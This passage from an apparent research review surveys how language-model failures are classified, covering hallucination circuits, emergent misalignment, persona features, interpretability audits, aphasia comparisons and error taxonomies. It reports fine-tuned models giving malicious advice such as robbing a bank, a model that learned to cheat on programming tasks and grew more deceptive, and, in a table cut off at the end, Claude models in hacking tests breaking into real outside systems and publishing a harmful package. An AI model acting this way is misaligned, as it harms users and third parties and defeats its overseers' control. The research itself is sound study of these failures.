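The interventions were strong, since the added direction was about twice as large as the model's normal activity. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

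Lindsey and colleagues found a related circuit in Haiku and traced more of its parts. In a chat, features that respond to the conversation format activate a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question. Haiku's default is therefore to decline. If it recognises a name, "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" group, and it replies. They tested this by changing the features:

| Request | Normal reply | Change | Result |
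|---|---|---|---|
| The sport of Michael Batkin, an unknown name | Declines | Strengthen "known answer" | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Weaken "known answer" | Sometimes gives a word that suggests uncertainty |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Strengthen "unknown name" | Not enough to make it decline |
| A paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers | Declines | Strengthen "known answer" | Invents an answer |
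| A paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher | Names a famous paper that he did not write | Greatly weaken "known answer" | Eventually declines |

Lindsey and colleagues describe these results without giving rates. They expected a different result in the third row. That result also differs from the one in Gemma, where strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model decline to answer a question about a famous player. The two models seem to have similar but not identical mechanisms.

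The Karpathy error is the only one in the table that occurred without intervention. Haiku recognised the name, which partly switched off the refusal, but it could not recall a paper by him. This suggests a class of failure that could be called mistaken recognition, in which a model invents a fact because it recognises a name but cannot recall the answer. Such errors should be most common for fairly well-known people whose details are rare in the training text. DeepSeek-V3's error about Adam Kalai's birthday could be an example, though confirming this would require examining the model's internal activity.

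This class of failure complements the statistical account of hallucination. Next-word training explains why a model produces plausible guesses. Without the chat format, for example, Haiku continued the sentence about Batkin's sport with "pickleball". Later training added the refusal, and the circuit explains why the refusal sometimes fails to stop the guess.

However, an investigator cannot identify mistaken recognition from this intervention alone. Weakening the "known answer" features also made Haiku less certain about Michael Jordan, whose sport it knew. If Haiku repeated a common misconception about a famous person, the same change might well make it decline to answer, even though the error came from a falsehood in the training text. The investigator would also have to show that the model lacked the fact, perhaps by asking for it in many different ways, as Kim and colleagues did.

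### Emergent misalignment and persona features

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. It then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that 20% of answers were malicious on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the code alone cannot explain it.

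This spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task is called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on bad advice can cause it too. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they generated 6,000 questions with wrong answers and trained a copy of GPT-4o on them. The copy trained on bad car advice told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. Copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned.

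To find the mechanism, the OpenAI team compared the models before and after this training on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the behaviour. Of 2.1 million features, they kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They steered GPT-4o with each one, examined the best 40 more closely, and selected ten. Strengthening these ten features made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening them reduced misalignment in the retrained copies.

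The most powerful of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. The researchers propose that next-word training teaches a model to represent many kinds of character, and that training on bad advice then strengthens the characters who would give it, because that makes the required answers more probable. They suggest the bad behaviour spreads because those characters also say other harmful things.

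The features helped predict failures. The toxic persona feature was already more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. The score rose only once 25% of the health data or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, which scored zero on the same test but had become more deceptive. This recalls the sabotage in Anthropic's reward-hacking study. Classifying failures by symptom would give no particular reason to connect bad car advice with cheating on code.

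Behavior varies within this class, though. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. None of the retrained models behaved exactly as expected from any single feature. As with the causes of a wrong birthday, recording several contributing features for each model is more accurate than assigning it to one.

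*Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), which involved Anthropic researchers, starts from the trait instead. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the researchers instruct a model to be evil and then to be kind, and take the difference between its average activity in the two conditions as a direction for "evil". Chen and colleagues found that narrow training moved models along such directions, which could account for emergent misalignment.

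### Later tests of the persona account

Other researchers have since repeated this work on open models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained four models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. From the features that had changed most, they selected those whose descriptions seemed relevant, such as manipulation or requests to break the rules, and steered the well-behaved models with them:

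| Model | Features selected | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 27% |

Steering three of the models with 50 random features from the same group almost never caused misalignment, so the effect was not just a result of disturbing the model. But a feature that causes misalignment in a healthy model is not always the one causing it in a misaligned model. The strongest features in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently correct misaligned copies across the three subjects.

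Nadaf tested more directly whether the persona comes first. Before any harmful training, he had Qwen2.5-14B process the same answers twice, with the speaker described once as reckless and once as careful. The differences in the model's internal activity gave a small set of directions. Removing these directions throughout training on bad advice reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without the bad-advice training, produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

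This is good evidence that the structure existed before the harmful training and helped misalignment form. But the removal also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice, so it may have taken away the ability to represent any bad character. When Nadaf removed the directions from an already misaligned model, only 36% of the misalignment disappeared. A part can therefore be necessary for a failure to develop without accounting for most of it afterwards.

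Li and colleagues dispute the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. They used the model's internal activity before the harmful training to measure how similar each of 822 test prompts was to the training data. The closer a prompt was to the data, the more evil the model's answer tended to be after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no such pattern. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that activity before the narrow training could predict alignment scores after it.

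Format also affected misalignment, which fell by 52.5% on average when Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content. They also compared the overall directions in which different datasets had moved a model called Olmo. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, medical and financial advice scored 0.77, but medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

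If this is right, "emergent misalignment" is a symptom with at least two mechanisms, and using the repair for one on the other could make matters worse. This need not contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that the toxic persona feature was active in every misaligned model they examined, because two models could share that feature and still differ in the sum of their changes. Wang and colleagues also found that insecure code produced the most distinctive pattern of features.

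The training method may matter as much as the data. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 models trained on insecure code drew on a misalignment persona when training adjusted only a small set of added weights, but moved away from it when training adjusted all the weights. The proposed reason is that a model with little room to change uses the persona as a shortcut, while one with more room can learn to write insecure code separately from the persona.

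There are also doubts about the examples all this work starts from. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misaligned models seemed to recover after a few good examples largely because of response length in the data, and finds only limited evidence of stable internal signatures. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that misalignment rates shift substantially when different judges score identical outputs. The judge decides in the first step which answers count as failures, so using a different judge could change which features seem to cause them.

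### Why a mechanism may need a human name

The default refusal has no obvious human counterpart. People sometimes mistake a familiar name for knowledge, but they do not start from "I can't answer" and drop it when they recognize the name. "Confabulation" would be a misleading name for the Karpathy error because it draws attention to the gap in memory. Haiku had a similar gap for Josh Batson but declined to answer, and the difference was that it recognized Karpathy's name.

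Emergent misalignment is much harder to describe without mentioning a character. Saying that a model trained on bad car advice "answers like a villain" makes it unsurprising that the model might recommend robbing a bank. Nobody would infer this from knowing only that feature 10 became more active.

Some failures in language models may arise through an internal representation of a type of person. Much of the models' training text is by or about people with fairly stable traits, and a model can predict a villain's next line better if it represents what villains are like. Later training can then strengthen that representation. An accurate account of the failure's mechanism would then have to include the human term, such as "villain". The philosophers Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, take persona research as evidence that models have internal directions that organise whole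 profiles of behaviour.

The ordinary helpful assistant seems to be a character too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links it to a direction in the model's activity that draws on familiar types of character, and reports that some conversations gradually move a model away from it. "The model is playing a character" therefore describes good behaviour as well as bad, and it diagnoses a failure only when researchers can specify which character and which features are involved.

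Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the human source of these features. The features that caused misalignment were most active on texts about villains, domination and harmful acts, and on sarcastic writing about many subjects. But training models on a selection of those texts did not reliably make them misaligned. Training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material had a stronger effect, with misalignment rates of up to 10.8%. Pairs based on random documents had a weaker effect, so the subject matter made some difference. The experiment tested only later training, so it cannot establish which texts created the features during next-word training.

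Even if the argument holds, it supports only a limited use of human terms. The word "villain" can describe the kind of person a feature represents, but the model's computation with that feature need not work like anything in a person's brain. The argument therefore gives little support to names taken from psychiatric disorders, which suggest that the model's process resembles the human one.

One reply is that the human element comes from the researchers, who write the labels. Lindsey and colleagues call their labels very rough interpretations, and Vetter and colleagues describe their selection of features as subjective. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses a language model to sort "evil" answers into the roots of evil proposed by the psychologist Roy Baumeister, such as sadism and threatened egotism. The results will therefore have a human structure whatever produced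 the answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn more generally that unclear concepts and too few causal tests lead researchers to read too much into models' behaviour.

Labels can be tested, however. If "toxic persona" is a good description, the feature should respond more to prompts that tell a model to play a rule-breaking character than to other attempts to get round its rules. Wang and colleagues found that, given one prompt of each kind, the feature responded more to the character prompt 93% of the time. Vetter and colleagues' comparison with random features also suggests that the descriptions are informative, but only partly, since about 80% of the features selected for their descriptions did not cause misalignment when strengthened.

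A label may also fit only in some contexts. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models encode a trait such as assertiveness differently depending on the character they are playing. A direction found when a model plays its ordinary assistant character could therefore measure the same trait poorly when it plays a villain.

The known-entity features depend less on interpretation, because Ferrando and colleagues defined "known" by whether the model got facts right. Persona features can't be checked against facts in this way. Researchers could avoid the persona label by using a feature's number, but the numbers differ between models. The toxic persona is feature 10 in GPT-4o, and its closest match in Gemma 3 is feature 16410. Vetter and colleagues call the two similar because both respond to requests for an "evil" or unrestricted character and make the model speak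 like one. Researchers could instead match features by their measured effects on a fixed set of questions, but they would still have to decide what to measure, and so far they have scored "misalignment" and "evilness".

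## Tests of sorting and correcting errors by internal activity

Researchers chose the invented Karpathy paper and the villainous car advice for close study, but a classification also has to cover errors that weren't handpicked. A fairer test takes every failure on a fixed set of tasks and checks whether the failures can be grouped by the model's internal activity.

### An audit of GPT-2 Small

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran such a test on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights. Each prompt was a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They generated 300 prompts by varying the names, place, wording and object, with eight possible objects. The model completed 239 correctly and 61 incorrectly.

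For every prompt, the researchers recorded the activity about two-thirds of the way through the model and used a published sparse autoencoder to rewrite it as 24,576 features. They compared each feature's average activity on failures with its average on successes. After a strict correction for the number of comparisons, 146 features still differed. The largest difference was in feature 17,491, which averaged 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes.

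An automatic label links this feature to cryptographic keys. One of the eight objects was "the keys", and the feature was active on the 45 prompts that contained it and on almost no others. GPT-2 Small failed 93.3% of those prompts, compared with 7.5% of the rest. A neat explanation would be that the word activates the wrong meaning, which then interferes with working out who receives the keys. Moghadasi and Ghaderi first read the result this way, then tested it:

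- **Removal.** They subtracted the feature from the model's activity and ran the 45 prompts again. If it had caused the failures, accuracy should have risen. Instead it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two.
- **Raw activity.** A simple classifier predicted failures as well from the 768 numbers of the original activity as from the 100 best features.
- **Repetition.** Across five sets of prompts, the model always failed between 75% and 93.3% of the prompts with "the keys", but feature 17,491 showed the largest difference in only one set.

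The comparison with raw activity uses AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Feature 17,491 was active on 42 of the 61 failures and 3 of the 239 successes. It is therefore active only on the failure in about 68% of pairs and inactive on both in about 31%, so its AUROC is about 0.68 plus half of 0.31, or 0.84. The 100 best features together reached 0.927, and the raw activity reached 0.929.

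The audit found a real class of failures, but a word in the prompt defines it, so counting the failures for each object would have found it without looking inside the model. The failed removal does not rule out an internal cause that involves several features or an earlier layer. Internal activity was much less informative for the 19 failures without keys. Only five features differed reliably, and no clear second group emerged.

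These results come from one task and one layer of a model too small to follow instructions, so they are weak evidence of how a current model's failures would sort. The three checks are more widely useful, because without them feature 17,491 would have looked like an explanation.

### Failures on standard benchmarks

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, examined more varied failures by small Qwen3 models on tests of instruction-following, mathematics, programming and agent tasks. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong word or word fragment and an alternative that would have led toward a correct answer. They then traced the model's preference for the wrong choice back through the model's layers to the prompt. In one case, a user asked for a travel plan without commas, but the model wrote a comma. The trace showed that the word "commas" in the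 instruction had too little influence.

The researchers could explain only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark. They could not explain most of the others because they found no single replacement that would have corrected the answer. Among the explained failures, the most common pattern was that relevant words had too little influence. Many mathematical errors remained unexplained.

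The sorting was also hard to reproduce. Two people labelling the patterns independently agreed on 39% to 58% of cases at first, and on 83% of a programming sample after discussing the definitions. Tan, Zhang and colleagues also tried automatically grouping 23 cases that the influence of the prompt's words had not explained. Groups based on how the wrong preference grew from layer to layer did not match groups based on where it came from, so the failures did not fall into natural types.

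*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. On arithmetic and logic problems, attribution graphs for correct reasoning steps differed in structure from those for incorrect steps. In one example, the researchers corrected a subtraction error by amplifying a multiplication feature. However, telling wrong steps from right ones does not show that the wrong ones can be sorted by cause, and one correction is not enough to estimate how often such corrections work.

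### Damaged models and aphasic patients

Other researchers start from a known internal cause by deliberately damaging a model. They then check whether its errors fit categories developed for patients with aphasia, a loss of language ability after brain damage, often from a stroke.

*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) compared how 88 patients and LLaVA 1.6, a model with 13 billion weights that processes pictures and text, named the same 175 pictures. The researchers added random noise to LLaVA's weights, one layer at a time and at many strengths, and collected about 37 million responses. A program sorted these into the eight categories used for the patients' responses.

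According to a common theory, a person naming a picture first selects a word by its meaning and then assembles its sounds. LLaVA has no stage for assembling sounds, so Yang and colleagues predicted that patients and the model would make errors of meaning on the same pictures, but that their errors of sound would not fall on the same pictures. For each category of error, they ranked the pictures by how often it occurred in patients and in the model, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

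| Category | Possible response to a picture of a cat | Predicted match | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | "Cat" | Yes | 0.50 |
| Semantic error | "Dog" | Yes | 0.32 |
| Mixed error, close in meaning and sound | "Rat" | Yes | 0.41 |
| Unrelated word | "Chair" | Yes | 0.44 |
| Nonword close to the right word | "Cag" | Unclear | 0.35 |
| No response | Silence | Unclear | 0.42 |
| Formal error, a real word that sounds similar | "Mat" | No | 0.11 |
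| Neologism, an invented word unlike the right one | "Florp" | No | 0.08 |

All six firm predictions held, and the last two correlations were too small to distinguish from zero. The matches are moderate, though, and show only that the patients and LLaVA had trouble with the same pictures. With missing responses excluded, the patients' most frequent error on a picture was never the same as LLaVA's. On hard pictures, patients tended to produce nonwords or similar-sounding words, while LLaVA tended to give no response or a neologism.

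The nonwords are especially hard to fit into the human scheme because they occurred on the same pictures in both groups, although LLaVA cannot assemble sounds wrongly. Yang and colleagues conclude that different mechanisms produced them in the two groups. An investigator who saw only the category "nonword" could not tell which mechanism had operated. Yang and colleagues also disturbed four smaller models, but compared them with patients only on correct naming.

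*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) tried to reproduce whole types of aphasia in 11 models. Speech in Broca's aphasia is halting and fragmented, while in Wernicke's aphasia it is fluent but makes little sense. The researchers silenced attention heads, which are components that carry information between words, until a model told the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a sandwich as a patient might. They classified the output with a classifier trained on people's transcripts. They had to add a class with no human counterpart, "model scrambles", for endless loops, stray brackets and similar output.

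The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and type of speech. But when the models with Broca-like or Wernicke-like damage answered other prompts, the classifier assigned only one of their 184 answers to the intended type. Steering an undamaged model by adding the average difference between patients' and healthy speakers' transcripts to its activity worked better, producing the intended type in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts. The silenced heads therefore affected the answer to a single prompt but were not a general mechanism for Broca-like or Wernicke-like speech.

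Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, give the strongest evidence against applying the human types to models. They damaged five models with about a billion weights each and had another model check 112,426 outputs for symptoms of aphasia. Every symptom they looked for appeared, but in different proportions than in the human texts. Repetition loops occurred in 43.4% of the models' outputs and 10.9% of the human texts, while difficulty finding words occurred in 0.3% and 22.2%. Some of the loops may have occurred because the models were set to always choose the most probable next word, which encourages repetition.

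The symptoms also combined differently in human and model texts. In a sample labelled by speech specialists, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical syndrome, but none of the 255 model texts did. In the human texts, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together, compared with three pairs in the model texts. A syndrome is useful because a doctor who sees some of its symptoms can expect the others. The human terms can describe single symptoms in a damaged model, but they support few such predictions.

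### Hazards that a probe detects and the output misses

Classifying errors by internal activity would be most useful if it led to a repair. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested this on 400 patient messages and case descriptions. Doctors had judged that 144 contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model Qwen2.5-7B, when asked whether each case needed action, flagged 65 of those 144 (45.1%).

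The researchers then trained probes to distinguish hazardous cases from benign ones using the model's internal activity. The best probe had an AUROC of 98.2%, meaning it would score a random hazardous case above a random benign one 98.2% of the time. Basu and colleagues subtracted 45.1 from 98.2 and reported a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its behaviour.

That figure is the difference between two unlike measures. AUROC compares pairs of cases and needs no cut-off, while 45.1% is the share of hazards flagged at one cut-off. A model that flagged every message would score 100% on the second measure without being able to tell hazards from safe messages. Comparing accuracy is fairer. The best probe was right in 96% of cases and the model's outputs in 70%. The keywords used to read the outputs also missed some valid warnings, such as advice to contact "the patient's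 healthcare provider". A better set of rules raised the share of hazards flagged to 72.9% and cut the reported gap to 25 points.

The mix of cases may also have raised the probe's score. Of the 144 hazards, 132 were in cases that a doctor had written for the study, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real messages. A probe that only distinguished written cases from real ones would have an AUROC of about 83%. "Knowledge" therefore probably overstates what the probe found, especially as the model may not use that information when it answers.

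Basu and colleagues next tried four ways of correcting the answers. The table gives the best main result for each:

| Method | What it changes | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept steering | Switches off 20 hazard-related concepts in Steerling-8B, a model built around labelled concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Feature steering | Holds 20 hazard-related features in Qwen at their usual level for detected hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
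| Activation patching | Adds the average difference between detected and missed hazards at layer 22 of Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| "Truthfulness" steering | Adds a difference of the same kind at layer 23, more strongly | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The strongest method raised the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80 and left 60 of the original misses uncorrected. The steering direction probably mattered, because random directions at half the strength corrected 3 misses and turned 9 detections into misses, but the researchers did not test random directions at full strength. The counts cover only hazardous cases, so they exclude any false alarms the steering added.

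Concept steering did no better than changing random concepts, which corrected 26 misses but turned 29 correct detections into misses. Feature steering failed completely, but this is weaker evidence because Basu and colleagues had to train their own sparse autoencoder on just these 400 cases. About 1,455 of its features were active at once, too many for a sparse description of the activity.

### The value of a cause without a repair

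None of these experiments on GPT-2 Small and Qwen fully located a cause, but their findings can still be useful. Basu and colleagues suggest running the probe as a separate monitor that sends suspicious cases to a person. This can work even if no one knows why the model fails, but the monitor should first have to outperform a classifier that reads only the message. The probe's AUROC was already 96% at the first layer, so reading deeper layers may add little.

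A diagnosis can also rule out some repairs. If the model already has the information about a hazard, supplying more medical facts is less likely to help than training it to respond differently. Basu and colleagues propose such training but did not test it. Once the makers of a test know that "the keys" causes trouble, they can report results for each object separately, even if nobody finds the mechanism. By the five criteria for a classification, these classes help with prediction but not yet with repair.

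A symptom can also disappear without the model being repaired. In the study of language impairment, removing the matching aphasia direction from damaged models ended the intended symptom in 53 of 54 cases, but 52 of the resulting answers were scrambled. Removing a random direction ended the symptom almost as often.

### Three obstacles

One symptom can have several mechanisms. The missed hazards ranged from drug interactions to emergencies in pregnancy, yet the steering applied a single average correction to all of them. If half the misses needed a shift of +1 along some direction and the other half needed a shift of −1, the average correction would be zero, even though the right shift would fix each half. Sorting the misses by mechanism first would solve this, but researchers would need some evidence about the mechanisms to do so.

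One mechanism can also serve several behaviours, so a change that repairs one may damage another. In the same model and task, the heads behind Broca-like and Wernicke-like speech had a median overlap of 54% of the smaller set, and across all the pairs they shared three times as many heads as chance would predict. Researchers can sometimes separate the shared part. The directions for the two types were very similar, but after the researchers subtracted what was common to all aphasia, the remaining Wernicke direction still produced answers that the classifier judged Wernicke-like in all 22 combinations of model and task.

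Features found in one model may not carry over to another. In GPT-2 Small, even a new set of prompts usually changed which feature ranked highest. Coarser patterns can be more stable. Roll and colleagues found that damage to attention and damage to the feed-forward parts, which process each word separately, each produced a similar symptom profile across three families of small models. But in a model with seven billion weights, damage to a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, and the difference between the two kinds of damage reappeared only when they damaged several layers at once.

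Developers would therefore have to repeat an internal audit for each new model. The audit took about twenty minutes on a laptop for GPT-2 Small, which had a published autoencoder. No such autoencoder was available for Qwen2.5-7B, and the features that Basu and colleagues extracted themselves did not change any answers.

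## How the schemes sort recorded failures

Basu and colleagues could examine a model's internal activity and test it on 400 cases that doctors had already judged. People who sort recorded failures usually have much less, often only a wrong answer, an engineer's notes or a news report. To see what they can learn from such records, it helps to separate four things that people often run together. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, distinguish them as follows:

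- **Failure events** are individual errors, such as one wrong birthday.
- **Categories** are the labels that researchers choose for groups of events.
- **Hidden failure modes** are the underlying clusters that the categories approximate. Nobody can observe them directly.
- **Interventions** are repairs, such as letting a model run code or search a database.

### Counting categories

The number of categories depends on how finely researchers divide the events, so it is weak evidence of the number of hidden modes. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study of 14 models in which two types of Python error made up 86% of the failures on a programming benchmark. One of them, AssertionError, usually means only that the program ran and gave a wrong answer, so it would include both a misread question and a forgotten special case.

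The same problem affects their estimate of how many failures researchers would have to examine to find new modes. They assume that in one fixed setting, researchers who have examined T failures will have found at most

A + σ ln T

categories, up to some ceiling. If A is zero and 10,000 failures yield 17 categories, σ is 17/9.2, or about 1.85, which is the value they use for planning. If the limit is tight, finding five more categories then takes e^(5/1.85), or about 15, times as many failures. But suppose the researchers had split each category in two. They would have 34 categories, σ would be about 3.7, and five more would take only about four times as many failures. The models and their errors would be exactly the same. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently measured how well categories track the hidden modes.

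Categories do not match repairs one to one. Letting a model run code can remove errors in arithmetic, unit conversion, counting and dates, which many lists put in separate categories. A wrong birthday usually falls into one category but can need any of several repairs.

Arbuzov and colleagues also argue that a finite set of repairs can be enough only where the tasks, tools, documents and standards stay fixed, as in a system that reviews one kind of contract. Across all possible uses, new kinds of failure could keep appearing. A list that covers one company's failures well may therefore fit another's poorly.

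### Classes from the text of errors

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures from a wide range of tests. Its method, ErrorMap, has two stages. In the first, a language model judge reads the question, the wrong answer, any reference answer and some correct answers from other models. It breaks the task into the steps a correct answer needs, finds the first major error, and gives it a short label. In the second stage, a language model groups the labels into categories, revises the categories as it reads more labels, and assigns each error to one of them.

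ErrorAtlas has 17 main classes of failure. The classes come from a sample of roughly 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets, about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset. The most common class is logical reasoning error, followed by missing required element, computation error, incorrect identification and specification misinterpretation.

In the second of these, models left out a detail or ignored a condition in the question. This happened often, but Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found little research on it. A developer could use that finding without knowing the cause, for example by testing a new model for omissions.

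They present the classes as reasons why models fail. But the judge sees only text, so most of the classes are finer descriptions of symptoms. Three failures from earlier sections would probably fall into these classes:

| Failure | Likely class | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong birthday | Factual error | A missing fact, a reward for guessing or a misleading document |
| A miscount of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" | Counting error | The model processes the word in fragments |
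| Option A, chosen after reasoning that supports another option | Answer selection error | Every right answer in later training was at A |

The third class is accurate, but it would also fit a model that made a careless slip once.

Recording only one error per failure keeps the counts simple but hides later errors and joint causes. The method also requires answers that contain some explanation, so the researchers concentrated on tasks that produce it. They observed no overlaps among the 17 categories, though some boundaries look unclear. For instance, "specification misinterpretation" includes wrongly formatted inputs, which could also count as formatting errors or tool misuse.

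A language model does the labelling, so the question is whether its labels are correct, rather than the usual one of whether two people agree. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues checked the stages for accuracy, robustness and coverage.

### Classes from one agent's incidents

An operator with a system's code and logs can trace a failure much further back. Wu (2026) did this in *When Errors Become Narratives* for a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its user. Between April and June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while all its automatic checks reported that it was working.

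Wu first sorted the incidents by location, meaning the job or file that had failed, but then discarded that version. The same fault kept appearing in unrelated jobs, so knowing the location did not help to predict or prevent the next failure. For example, programmers had copied the same error-suppressing code into many places. One program that searched for this code everywhere could protect all the jobs at once. Wu therefore sorted by mechanism, which here means the way an error escaped notice:

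| Class | What happens | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Environment quirk | Correct code meets unexpected behaviour in the computer it runs on | 1 |
| Design-assumption mismatch | The code relies on something that is not true in actual use | 4 |
| Error swallowing and dilution | Part of the system discards an error or strips out its cause | 5 |
| Chained fabrication | A language model turns corrupted input into a confident false report | 4 |
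| Operational omission and blind spots | Somebody skips a step, or a diagnostic tool cannot see the problem | 8 |

In one case of chained fabrication, a malformed character made a request fail, and the program saved the resulting error messages as research notes. A language model assigned to find trends in the notes then wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the system sent the analysis to the user. The user would reasonably have called this a hallucination, but the most important repair was a one-line change that kept error messages out of the notes and left the model unchanged.

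Wu also divides almost every incident into three layers: a trigger, an amplifier that spreads the fault, and a concealer that hides it. In this case the malformed character was the trigger, and saving error messages as notes was the amplifier. Wu found that when a failure came back, the earlier repair had fixed only the trigger.

The classes were much more useful for preventing repeats than for predicting failures. Wu reviewed 15 incidents and judged that the existing checks could not have fully caught any of them beforehand, but could have given partial warning of two. Checks added afterwards would at least partly block the same class of failure in 13. In 12 of the 15, the problem involved something nobody had thought to check.

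Wu and Claude sorted the incidents together, so there is no measure of agreement between classifiers. Both had also helped to build and run the system. The five classes have stayed the same over the last nine incidents, but the same two classifiers sorted those too. The corpus covers only one system and leaves out failures that nobody has noticed.

Some of the boundaries between classes are doubtful too. Wu describes chained fabrication as starting with a failure from another class, so the platform crisis could fit two classes. In another case classed as chained fabrication, the call to the model had failed and a simple text filter produced leftover headings that looked like a weekly review, so no model had fabricated anything.

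### Classes from incomplete public reports

Outsiders who study real accidents rarely have code or logs. The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm, mostly from the news. Pittaras and McGregor's *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* introduces a scheme for classifying these reports, called Goals, Methods and Failures. The scheme starts with the information that reports usually include and works towards what they usually omit.

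One of their examples is a translation error on Facebook. A Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic, Facebook translated it as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The annotator proceeds as follows:

1. Record the system's goal, here translation, which the report makes clear.
2. Look up earlier incidents with the same goal, such as a case of gender bias in Google Translate.
3. Use these, the report and expert knowledge to infer the method, here a neural network.
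4. Infer the likely technical causes, here biased and limited training data.

For each label, the annotator cites the relevant passage, explains the choice, and marks the label "known" if it is almost certain or "potential" if it is only probable. An incident can have several causes, and annotators assigned an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 causes to each of the first 41 incidents.

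They marked 48.68% of all these labels as known. That figure probably overstates how well the failures were diagnosed, because a system's goal is nearly always known. If every goal was known, only about 39% of the labels for methods and causes were.

The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page now lists "generalization failure" as a known cause in 68 incidents, more than any other. A limited dataset is the most common potential cause, listed in 26 incidents, but it is not among the five most common known causes. This may be because outsiders can see that a system failed in a new situation but cannot inspect its training data. "Lack of transparency", listed as a known cause in 42 incidents, is closer to an assurance failure than to a cause.

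Pittaras and McGregor report no agreement score for their annotators. They treat disagreement as a sign that the system itself is opaque and hard to diagnose. That is plausible when an incident report gives few details, but vague labels would also cause disagreement. An agreement score for well-documented incidents could help separate the two causes.

Using earlier incidents as a guide can also spread errors. If annotators wrongly blame limited data in one translation case, others may make the same guess in the next, and the count will make the guess look well supported. The marks for uncertainty and the cited passages make such errors easier to find. With them, the scheme also reflects uncertainty more accurately than one that makes annotators pick a single cause from a short news report.

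### Four incidents in security tests

The differences between schemes are easier to see when they all classify the same events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. In each test, the model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look.

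| Model | What happened | How its written reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Part of a simulation |
| An internal research model | Its assigned target shut down, and it entered an unrelated company's system, then stopped | Part of a replica of the internet, and later a real company |
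| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Real, but part of the exercise |
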